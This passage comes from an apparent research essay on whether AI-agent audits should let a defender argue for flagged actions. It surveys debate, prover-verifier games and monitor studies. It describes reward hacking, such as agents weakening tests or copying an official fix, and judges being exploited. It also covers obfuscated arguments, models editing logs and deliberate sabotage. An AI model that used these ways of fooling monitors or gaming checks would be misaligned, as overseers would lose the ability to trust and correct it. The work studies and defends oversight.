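Training could make an unopposed defender more dangerous. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model practiced mathematics problems and was rewarded according to a weaker model's verdict. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when it trained alone, but it kept improving and the judge stayed accurate when it trained against a critic. However, the critic can also learn to exploit the judge unless the training limits what the critic can do. A developer who rewarded a defender for each cleared action, as the economic models suggest,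 would be using the same arrangement that led the model to exploit the judge.

### A test on conduct instead of answers

All of these experiments involve answers to questions. A judge can check an answer by tracing a program or comparing two grids, but it can't check an agent's intent this way, and the record may not include the document that settles whether the user authorized an action. The proposers also believed their solutions were correct, while an agent that misbehaved on purpose would know which facts to leave out.

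The right verdict on conduct can be unclear, which makes a debate hard to grade. Elasky and colleagues had this problem in earlier work on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks. Debate appeared to make the judge endorse 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when it read only the program. They traced the difference to faulty tasks. One asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, which gives ten days, but the hidden test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge agreed with them, and the test counted this as a mistake. A later review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Whether an instruction like "clean up my branches" covers a particular branch is at least as ambiguous as these tasks.

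Part of a suitable test already exists. *Back to Basics* (2026) sets the monitor's threshold so that it flags only a fixed share of benign runs, then counts how many malicious runs it catches. This prevents a defense from looking good merely because the judge clears more runs, benign and malicious alike.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), monitors rated 50 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 carried out office tasks. In 25 of them, the agent also pursued a hidden malicious task and showed made-up reasoning that looked innocent. Under the instructions, any action beyond the user's request counted as concerning, even if it did no harm. The study compared single monitors with groups, but nobody argued for the agent. With only 25 malicious runs, each one caught or missed changes the catch rate by 4 percentage points.

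A test that could settle the question would start with matched pairs of actions that a monitor had already flagged. In some pairs, the user would have authorized the action in only one version. In others, the agent would have a hidden aim in only one version. People with all the facts would label each version before anyone argued about it, and the researchers would drop the cases on which the labelers disagreed.

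The same judge would then rule on every action four times: with the record alone, with a defense, with a critique from a model that was free to agree, and with both a defense and a critique. The researchers would compare catch rates at the same false-alarm rate. To reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, they would need about 300 harmful actions in each condition, or fewer if the same actions appeared in all four.

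Suppose an unopposed defense led the judge to clear more authorized and unauthorized actions by similar amounts, as happened for right and wrong answers with Claude Opus 4.5. The results on consultancy would then apply to conduct too, and no audit should let a defender argue unopposed. If the catch rate rose instead, the judge would be learning something from the defense. The researchers could then repeat the test with the most persuasive of 16 defenses, as Khan and colleagues did with their consultants. A judge that can tell a sound defense from a persuasive one should not clear more harmful actions as the defenses become more persuasive.

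## Whether a defense can be made checkable

A judge that can't reliably tell a sound defense from a merely persuasive one could stop weighing arguments and rule only on what it can verify. Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. In an audit, the defender would be the prover, the judge the verifier, and the statement that the flagged action was benign.

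### Completeness and soundness

Completeness means that an honest defender can get a benign action cleared. Soundness means that no defender, however able, can get a harmful action cleared except with small probability. For a flagged action a, with numbers c and s fixed in advance:

Completeness: if a is benign, Pr(the judge clears a, given an honest defender) ≥ c.

Soundness: if a is harmful, Pr(the judge clears a, given defender D) ≤ s, for every possible D.

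The probabilities come from random choices within the procedure, such as which files the judge inspects. A good procedure has c close to 1 and s close to 0.

The hypothetical defense stage in the first worked example cleared 90% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones. These rates are averages over many cases with one defender, so they don't show that c = 0.9 and s = 0.1. A soundness of 0.1 has to hold for each harmful action and against the best defense anyone could write. Establishing that requires an argument about how the checks work, because an experiment can only refute it, by finding a defense that succeeds more than 10% of the time.

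Combining checks can reduce the errors. Suppose independent checks each wrongly pass 10% of harmful actions and wrongly fail 10% of benign ones. If the judge clears an action only when two checks both pass it, the judge wrongly clears 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful actions, but correctly clears only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of benign ones. If the judge instead follows the majority of three checks, both error rates fall to 2.8%. The table applies each rule to the 90 true and 4,995 false flags from the first example.

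| Rule for clearing | Harmful actions cleared | Benign actions cleared | Precision of the remaining flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check passes | 9 | 4,496 | 14% |
| Two of two pass | 0.9 | 4,046 | 8.6% |
| Two of three pass | 2.5 | 4,855 | 38% |

These figures assume that checks err independently, which may not be true of language models. Two runs of the same model on the same log tend to misread the same passages. Suppose that for 5% of harmful actions there is a defense that always fools the model, and that it errs independently on about 5.3% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. Two checks would then both clear 5.3% of harmful actions, instead of the 1% expected if all errors were independent, and twenty checks would still all clear 5%.

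Repeated readings of one brief can all fail for the same reason, and a capable defender makes this worse by looking for defenses that always work. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that model judges favor some answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them, and that a prover could exploit these biases. Checks of different records, such as the user's messages, the file permissions and the backup log, are less likely to all fail for the same reason.

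### How debate shortens the judge's work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two agents to argue against each other in front of a human. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the paper treats as empirical. If the claim holds, both agents do best by telling the truth.

The paper supports the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge alone can settle problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. With one advocate who supplies evidence that the judge can check, the judge can settle problems in NP. With two opposed advocates who play perfectly and have enough turns, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, some of which may take exponentially many steps to solve directly.

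For example, Alice might claim to have counted the prime numbers up to about a trillion. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a half he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

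Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge needs to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single wrong step. For a computation of m steps, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds a wrong step if there is one.

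Some defenses are easier to check when an audit has an accuser as well as a defender. A defender can show that "the user authorized this" alone, by producing one document. No single document proves that "none of the deleted files was anyone's only copy," but one counterexample refutes it, so the judge would want an accuser to look for one.

Real models have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as the task grows. A person checking a legal contract, for example, would read a fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length.

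Soundness is a weaker guarantee in a debate than in a proof with one prover. The judge rarely clears a harmful action if an honest accuser takes part, but the theorem does not apply if the accuser is lazy or dishonest. The debaters also have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check.

A constant can also be large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the version of the theorem for human judgments that vary at random. The judge settles one disputed step by drawing 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150 times a measure of how strongly the outcome depends on small errors. If that measure is 1, the judge needs more than four million samples. The theorem shows what is possible in principle and doesn't estimate the work a practical audit would take.

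Holland and colleagues argue that soundness does not stop a debater from conveying information unrelated to the verdict. A debater can often choose among several true arguments that would all win, and the choice itself can convey such information. In their model, the amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A defender could win a deserved acquittal with true arguments and still select facts that make the judge more lenient in later cases. Resetting the judge before each case would limit this.

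### Flaws that neither side can find

One problem in debate theory is obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. The standard example uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime. But to win, the honest debater has to say which range contains a factor, and no known method can find it in a reasonable time.

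Something similar could happen in an audit of a large code change. The defender divides the change into a hundred modules and claims that each one is harmless. The accuser knows that data leaked after the change but can't find the module responsible. If the rules require the accuser to name it, the defender wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The prover still divides the claim into subclaims, but the opponent, called the estimator, only assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't identify a large error in these estimates, so it gains very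 little from obfuscation.

The soundness result is that, on average over the questions, an honest estimator can win with computing power comparable to the prover's. However, the bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the theorem suits arguments that divide into only a few parts at a time.

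Completeness requires the argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, then

Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε,

where a small ρ means a stable argument. The protocol rejects true arguments that are too unstable, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. In an audit, these would be false alarms that the defense fails to remove. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier preprint's main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

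Many defenses are unstable by this measure. If an action is benign only when k separate conditions all hold, an error in any one overturns the defense. Because the errors could fall on different conditions at different times, the chance that the conclusion changes can reach kε, so ρ = k. Redundant evidence lowers ρ. If three records each support the same authorization and any two are enough, ρ is 1.5 instead of the 3 it would be if the defense needed all three.

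*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) uses the same measure in a simpler protocol. The opponent either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a random subclaim to examine. In the paper's example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must not support it. Checking one at random exposes an error with probability at least 1/4, and checking eleven raises that to about 96%. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single miscited paper could overturn it, so her opponent, Bob, would have to check all 50.

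Unlike the earlier result, this one holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers but no information about how they reached them.

Random checks are useful for only some claims about the 400 deleted files. If the defender claims that most of the files were temporary, and this is far from true, a small random sample will usually expose the lie. But if it claims that none of them was a colleague's only copy, and one was, checking a file at random finds that one with probability 1/400. The judge would need a program that looks up all 400 files in the backup index, or an accuser who knows which file to check.

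An audit may not always need the accuser. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They construct proofs that need only one prover, for computations whose result stays correct even if a small fraction ε of the human judgments or database lookups behind it are wrong. The number of judgments or lookups the verifier needs then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, not with the size of the task. But they also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because the verifier has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them being right.

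### The assumptions of a safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe in practice. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

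The argument has four steps. First, training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. Second, playing well means giving correct answers in all but a small share of cases. Third, continued training keeps that share small after deployment. Fourth, the setting can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

Each step relies on assumptions that an audit would also need. The agent must not deliberately avoid good strategies during training to prevent the training from reinforcing them. The debate protocol must defeat obfuscated arguments, and the questions must have stable answers. Human judges must not make serious systematic errors, since only random errors average out. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument on this basis. Their sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, but they wrote it before that protocol was published and its theorem corrected.

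The assumption that some mistakes are tolerable fits best when an audit covers actions that are easy to reverse. For important outputs, the sketch proposes running the debate several times and requiring the output to pass every time. This is the strict rule from the first table, so it is just as vulnerable to errors that recur in every run.

### Training a defender to give checkable answers

The theory specifies rules under which honest arguments win, but a model still has to learn to make arguments that a weak judge can check. Prover-verifier games train the model (the prover) and the judge (the verifier) together. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for yes-or-no questions. The prover always tries to show that the answer is yes, much as a defender always argues that an action was benign, and the verifier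 has to learn when to believe the prover.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the game to grade-school math problems. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the helpful prover and with wrong ones when it plays the sneaky prover. Training alternates between the verifier, which learns from the solutions of all earlier rounds, and the prover, which is trained against the new verifier.

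Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training never used their judgments. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws had become subtler. A company that trained a defender this way would also produce a model skilled at defending harmful actions. The company would need that model to train the judge but would have to keep it out of real audits.

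Kirchner and colleagues prove that their game has the desired kind of equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution. Trained networks only approximate this ability, and the experiments tested the verifier against a limited set of attacks.

Training the prover to write checkable solutions also made it less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. A defender with the same loss of accuracy would write clear defenses but miss some of the innocent explanations.

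Kim and Lee avoid the tax by dividing the work. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A second model, the faithful translator, then rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and the verifier learns to distinguish these from the faithful translations. The results on 1,024 test problems were as follows.

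| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the nearly equal accuracy is expected. The ordinary game's low score may be partly due to Kim and Lee's version, in which the prover did no reasoning before writing its proof. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

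In an audit, one model could search for an innocent explanation and another could turn the result into a list of claims, with a record for each. The risk is that a faithful translator will also reproduce the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, both translators argue for a wrong answer, and only the verifier can reject it.

### Guarantees when the checker makes mistakes

Most of this theory assumes that the verifier carries out its checks correctly, but Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption. They have in mind a person questioning a language model, but the formulas also apply to a model acting as judge if someone can justify the numbers that go into them.

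Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and r the lowest chance that the judge performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − r(1 − q).

The judge multiplies these bounds over successive checks and accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen level δ. If any check fails, the judge rejects the claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the judge then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the prover adapts its answers. If an honest prover supplies adequate evidence with probability at least a each time, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (ar)ⁿ.

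For example, if a check exposes half of all false claims, with r = 0.98 and a = 0.99, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.51. It passes five checks at most 3.5% of the time, while a true claim passes all five at least 86% of the time.

Weaker checks quickly become impractical. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements. In each check, the reviewer tests one requirement at random and is right 90% of the time. To keep the chance of accepting a flawed schedule below 5%, the reviewer must require more than 300 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a schedule that meets every requirement is then practically zero, because the guarantee allows for a mistake at every check.

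The theorem requires q and r to hold at every point in the conversation, whatever the prover has said before. It doesn't require the checks to be independent, but this condition may be just as hard to establish for a language model. A judge's average accuracy on a test set doesn't show that the condition holds. For a random draw from a complete list, q follows from the length of the list, and for a program that compares two file paths, r is close to 1. Neither number is available when a model judges whether an excuse sounds reasonable.

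Zhang and colleagues' experiments show how much a model verifier's usefulness can vary when it has no prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to multiple-choice questions. Haiku was useful on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where it accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones without any change to the answer. It was no help on harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

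When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted it in 6% of runs, or 9% when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model, a difference that could easily be chance. Haiku accepted Sonnet's own mistakes more often, at 15%, though those came from only 47 questions, which were presumably harder than average. The 6% and 9% rates cover only two ways of lying, and soundness would have to cover all of them.

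### Which claims the logs can settle

Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the debaters can't falsify the evidence they reveal. Two agents can't usefully debate a coin flip, for example, if nobody ever shows the coin. In an audit, the investigated agent must therefore be unable to alter the records. AIDA's agents could add to their shared record but couldn't change earlier entries. An agent with administrator access, however, might be able to edit the log that the judge relies on.

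With trustworthy records, the claims in a typical defense differ in how far a judge can check them.

| Claim in the defense | Record that could settle it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it | The user's messages | Whether the words cover this action |
| The file was in scope | The list of permitted paths | Whether the list matches what the user wanted |
| A nightly job restores the folder | The job's log and the backup | Whether the backup includes the newest files |
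| No data left the machine | A complete network log | Whether there was an unlogged route |
| The agent meant well | None | The whole claim |

The second claim is the easiest to check, because a program can compare the path in the log with the list. The first is harder because a program can confirm what the user wrote, but someone still has to decide what it permits, and Anthropic's classifier made many of its mistakes in deciding this. The user may also have withdrawn the permission later. The defender only has to find the approval, but the judge also has to search all the messages that followed to make sure none of them cancels it.

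A defender's claim about the agent's intent is hard to check. The agent's chain of thought may look like a record of its intent, but Howe and Carroll's models wrote reasoning that justified choices their training had already favored. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims from their guarantees when the evidence is unavailable or there is no usable standard of truth, and both conditions may apply to "the agent meant well." A judge could ignore intent and decide only whether the action was authorized, in scope and reversible.

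The defender's job would then be to find records rather than argue. It would name a message, ticket or log line, and a program would fetch the original and show it to the judge without the defender's commentary. An accuser could submit records, such as a message withdrawing permission, in the same way.

But even perfect checks only establish the claims that someone wrote down. An agent that is asked to write tests and deliberately writes weak ones has authorization, stays in scope and does nothing irreversible. Let g be the share of harmful actions that meet every written condition for clearance. If the checks wrongly pass a fraction s of the others, the judge clears at most

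g + (1 − g)s

of all harmful actions. With s = 1% and g = 15%, that is 15.9%, and reducing s to zero would only lower it to 15%. A company could estimate g without a defender or a judge by taking harmful actions from past incidents and control evaluations and counting how many satisfied every condition on its list.

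## How many harmful actions a defense clears along with the false alarms

Even when a judge can check every claim in a defense, some harmful actions will meet all the written conditions and be cleared. A company that adds a defense therefore accepts some missed harmful actions in exchange for fewer false alarms, and it needs to know when the trade is worthwhile.

### The break-even cost of a miss

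In the first worked example, the defense stage removed about 4,496 of the monitor's 4,995 false alarms, but it also wrongly cleared 9 of the 90 harmful actions the monitor had flagged. It therefore removed about 500 false alarms for each harmful action it cleared. Leaving aside its running cost, the defense is worthwhile only if clearing a harmful action is less than about 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

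More generally, let f be the share of false flags that the judge clears, m the share of true flags that the judge clears, and p the monitor's precision. The defense pays when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm < (f/m) × (1 − p)/p.

The first factor, 0.9/0.1 = 9, measures how well the defense stage separates benign actions from harmful ones. The second, 55.5, is the number of false flags for each true one. Most of the 500 therefore comes from the monitor's poor precision, not the quality of the defense.

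The table gives the break-even ratio for a judge who clears 90% of the false flags and a varying share of the true ones.

| Monitor's precision | 2% of true flags cleared | 10% cleared | 30% cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 2,498 | 500 | 167 |
| 10% | 405 | 81 | 27 |
| 50% | 45 | 9 | 3 |

A defense is harder to justify when the monitor is precise or when harm is common. *StepShield* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In its test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue, so about 60% of the flagged runs were rogue. At that precision, the defense in the example would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 0.1% of runs were rogue, that limit would rise to about 530 times for the same monitor.

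If a miss is not much worse than a false alarm, the company would do better to ignore the monitor altogether, which leaves 90 misses and no false alarms. The defense leaves about 500 false alarms and 9 misses, so it beats ignoring the monitor only if the 81 misses it prevents are worse than 500 false alarms, that is, if a miss is more than about 6 times as bad. The defense is therefore the best of the three options when a miss is between about 6 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

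A weaker judge is useful over a much narrower range. One who clears 50% of the false flags and 40% of the true ones is worth having only when a miss is about 46 to 69 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the company should ignore the flags, and above it someone should read them all.

For comparison, the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode would remove nearly 800 false alarms for each harmful action it cleared, if Anthropic's test results carry over to the example.

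### How the answer moves with the stakes

A ratio of 500 is easier to judge in hours or dollars. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorized AI agents on company computers, puts the time a security analyst spends on a false alarm at a few minutes. At five minutes each, 500 false alarms take about 42 hours, or one working week. If the analyst's time costs $60 an hour, a false alarm costs $5 and the break-even cost of a miss is about $2,500.

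The next table applies these figures to three kinds of harm. The costs per miss are made up.

| Result of a miss | Cost per miss | Saved on false alarms | Lost to 9 misses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untidy code change | $200 | $22,480 | $1,800 | +$20,680 |
| A lost day for a team of five | $2,400 | $22,480 | $21,600 | +$880 |
| A deleted production database | $100,000 | $22,480 | $900,000 | −$877,520 |

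If each false alarm takes an hour to investigate instead of five minutes, the break-even cost of a miss rises to about $30,000. Running the defense on all 5,085 cases would cost about $560 at AIDA's $0.11 per alert, which could change the decision only when the comparison is close, as in the second row.

Whether the defense saves money depends on the average cost of a miss rather than the typical cost. If eight of the nine cleared actions were untidy code changes and the ninth deleted a production database, the misses would cost $101,600 and the defense would lose money. A company could avoid this by not using the defense on flags for actions that could do serious damage. If those made up a tenth of the flags, the defense would still remove about 4,046 false alarms. But this works only if the monitor can recognize a dangerous action from the log, which is easy when a command deletes a database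 but hard when a program contains a subtle flaw.

Besides taking time to review, false alarms can make people trust a monitor less. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that a detector that interrupts every software build would lose its users' trust within a day. If people stop reading the flags, the company misses harmful actions that the monitor flagged.

The same thing happens when there are too few reviewers. If they have time for only 600 files and pick them at random from the 5,085 flags, they will find about 11 harmful actions. After the defense, only about 581 flags remain, so they can read them all and find 81 harmful actions. Here the defense prevents far more misses than it causes. The fair comparison, though, is with the 600 actions that the monitor rated most suspicious, which should contain many more than 11 harmful ones.

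Software projects have already had this problem. Agarwal recounts that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently closed their rewards program for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Only 1.8% of the monitor's flags in the worked example are correct, so its reviewers might well give up too.

Designers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they run and never blocks a benign one outright, so a false alarm causes some friction but doesn't break the user's work. Clearing false alarms has little benefit in such a system, but it helps more in an audit, where someone has to open a file and reconstruct what happened.

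### CourtGuard and a vote without sides

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure in which an attacker, a defender and a judge all work from written policy. The paper assesses chatbot answers, not the actions of agents, but it gives error counts both for the debate and for the same models voting without assigned sides, which is the comparison needed for an audit.

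A search program first finds the three most relevant passages in OpenAI's usage policies and a safety standard from MLCommons, an industry group. The attacker argues that the answer breaks policy or could lead to real harm. The defender responds with evidence of compliance, exemptions for research or education, and practical obstacles to misuse.

After two rounds, the judge scores the policy violation and the practical threat, each from 1 to 3. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe. To get an answer cleared, the defender has to bring one score down to 1 and the other to at most 2.

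Some of the defender's best arguments may carry little weight with the judge. Suleymanov and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore labels such as "educational" and "hypothetical" and to assess the content itself. Answers that contain a standard refusal phrase skip the debate and count as safe, so none of those clearances are due to the defender.

Across eight test sets, CourtGuard with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged an accuracy of 0.86 and an F1 score of 0.84. A vote among several copies of the same model had the same averages, and so did a single copy that reasoned before answering. With a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, CourtGuard averaged an accuracy of 0.87 and an F1 score of 0.86, slightly ahead of voting, which averaged 0.86 and 0.83.

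The errors themselves differ more than the averages. The table pools all eight sets, which contain 968 safe answers and 817 unsafe ones.

| Model | Procedure | False alarms (of 968) | Misses (of 817) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Single judge with reasoning | 107 | 160 |
| | Voting | 72 | 184 |
| | CourtGuard, one round | 52 | 230 |
| | CourtGuard, two rounds | 62 | 197 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Single judge with reasoning | 159 | 133 |
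| | Voting | 180 | 100 |
| | CourtGuard, one round | 128 | 134 |
| | CourtGuard, two rounds | 145 | 113 |

Compared with voting, the two-round debate had 13 more misses with both Llama and GPT-OSS, but 10 fewer false alarms with Llama and 35 fewer with GPT-OSS. It had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the single GPT-OSS judge. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

If these error rates held for the 5,085 flags in the worked example, using the debate instead of voting would prevent about 52 false alarms with Llama or 181 with GPT-OSS. With either model, it would also clear 1.4 more harmful actions. The break-even ratio would be 36 for Llama and 126 for GPT-OSS, both well below the hypothetical defense's 500.

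With both models, a second round of debate led the judge to condemn more answers, both safe and unsafe. With Llama, it added 10 false alarms and caught 33 more unsafe answers. A company that cares most about catching unsafe answers should prefer two rounds to one, but voting missed even fewer.

CourtGuard did well on XSTest, which measures overblocking by using harmless requests that contain alarming words. With Llama, its accuracy was 0.98 and its F1 score 0.95, compared with 0.97 and 0.91 for voting. The published rates imply that the set has 152 safe answers and 28 unsafe ones, and that CourtGuard wrongly flagged one safe answer and voting two. With GPT-OSS, CourtGuard raised 4 false alarms and voting raised 18, and each missed one unsafe answer. But a single GPT-OSS judge with a plain prompt also reached an accuracy of 0.98, with an F1 score of 0.93, so avoiding overblocking on this set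 didn't require a defender.

The written policy may matter more than having two sides argue. Suleymanov and colleagues had people label 850 answers to adversarial prompts according to the MLCommons standard. CourtGuard, which uses debate, was right on about 92% of these, compared with 77% to 78% for voting, but only CourtGuard had the standard. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a single model built to apply a written policy, also scored 92% without debate. CourtGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard both scored 90% at spotting vandalism in 100 Wikipedia edits using Wikipedia's own rules.

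Removing the retrieved policy also lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy on JailJudge, one of the eight sets, from 88.7% with both documents to 81.7%. An audit would probably gain more from a clear statement of what the agent may do than from a second advocate, as it did when Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave reviewers a written scope.

### Reviewers who argue that a flaw is not real

Dismissing a report of a software flaw is much like clearing a flag on an agent. Most reports are false, but wrongly dismissing one leaves a real flaw in place.

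Agarwal's reviewers, some of whom had to argue that a reported flaw was not real, rejected about 135 reports and let about 36 stand. In the two projects that used the final version of the procedure from the start, they rejected 25 of 30 reports (83%), slightly above the overall rate.

The reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a library that handles color in images. The flaw was an integer overflow, where a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. The reviewers thought that triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Another agent, assigned to make the attack work, then tried other image dimensions and found that a 4.8-kilobyte file could trigger the flaw. The procedure had no automatic step for reopening a rejected case, so this second look depended on a human overruling the reviewers.

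The opposite mistake also came from a shared assumption that nobody had tested. The nonexistent OpenSSL flaw that ten reviewers endorsed would have let an attacker learn about a secret key from how the program handled errors. The reviewers all assumed that a correctly formatted message meant the program had recovered the real key. When another agent tested the code, both tests with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing. In both cases, the reviewers' agreement made their assumption look more reliable than it was.

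After the OpenSSL case, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting a flaw, but not before rejecting one. That makes sense when a false report damages the researcher's reputation and wrongly rejecting a real flaw leaves the software no worse. Tsegai and colleagues chose the reverse rule for AIDA, and an audit of agents is closer to AIDA's situation.

Dismissing a warning properly is also harder than confirming it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) points out that a model can confirm a bug by finding one way to run the program that triggers the error, but to dismiss the warning it has to show that no way of running the program does. In the paper's system, EVIDENT, a language model reconstructs the surrounding code and a conventional analysis program decides whether the error is possible.

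The test used 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. When a language model made the final decision, accuracy was 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher than with EVIDENT because the model dismissed more false alarms. But it also missed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. If EVIDENT missed none, the model dismissed only about one or two additional false alarms for each bug it missed.

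*Sifting the Noise* (2026) compares three agent systems that filter warnings from security scanners. On one set of real Java programs, the best combination recognized 93.3% of the false alarms, but the paper warns that aggressive filtering can also suppress real flaws. The 93.3% is f in the formula above, and the break-even ratio depends just as much on m, here the share of real flaws the filter dismisses. At the monitor's 1.8% precision, the ratio would be about 2,590 if m were 2% and 173 if m were 30%.

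### A reviewer told to discard false alarms

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checked a small coding agent for reward hacking using the mildest form of defense, a reviewer with no advocate. A set of simple rules first flagged 546 of 2,499 runs for suspicious patterns in the agent's commands and code changes. A language model then reviewed the flagged runs, with a warning that most flags were false and instructions to "throw out the false positives, not to confirm the flag."

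The reviewer upheld 31 flags and cleared 515, so by its verdicts the rules had a precision of 5.7%. This high clearance rate isn't surprising, because the rules were deliberately broad. For example, they flagged many runs in which the agent had only looked through the project's history. The reviewer could use the dates to tell whether the agent had read older versions of a file, which is ordinary debugging, or a later version that contains the solution, which is cheating.

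The reviewer also had better evidence than the rules used. It saw the reference solution and the names of the hidden test files, so it could check whether an agent that edited a test was hiding a failure or updating the test to match a correct fix. Its instructions listed the common innocent explanations and required it to quote the record for every accusation. A defender could have argued the same points, but the reviewer didn't need one because it had the list and the facts.

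Kim and colleagues do not report how many cheating runs the reviewer wrongly cleared. They also do not say that anyone searched the 1,953 runs that the rules never flagged. They acknowledge that about five of the accusations of weakening tests are close calls, where the agent may have made an honest mistake.

The main text's figure of 2.5% of runs for confirmed attempts is hard to reconcile with the count of 31 in 2,499, which is only 1.2%. Kim and colleagues also state that the safeguards blocked every attempt, but in their worked example, a run downloaded the official fix, submitted the same change and received full marks, and they label that case effective. The leniency may have done little harm here, since a miss inflates a benchmark score and doesn't delete anyone's data. For a flag about a production system, a company would want to know the miss rate first.

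### Benign models in a blind audit

A careful investigation may avoid wrongly flagging benign models even without a defender. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a human auditor at Anthropic, working with an automated one, to assess five models. Three were trained to sabotage the company's work openly and two were benign. The auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

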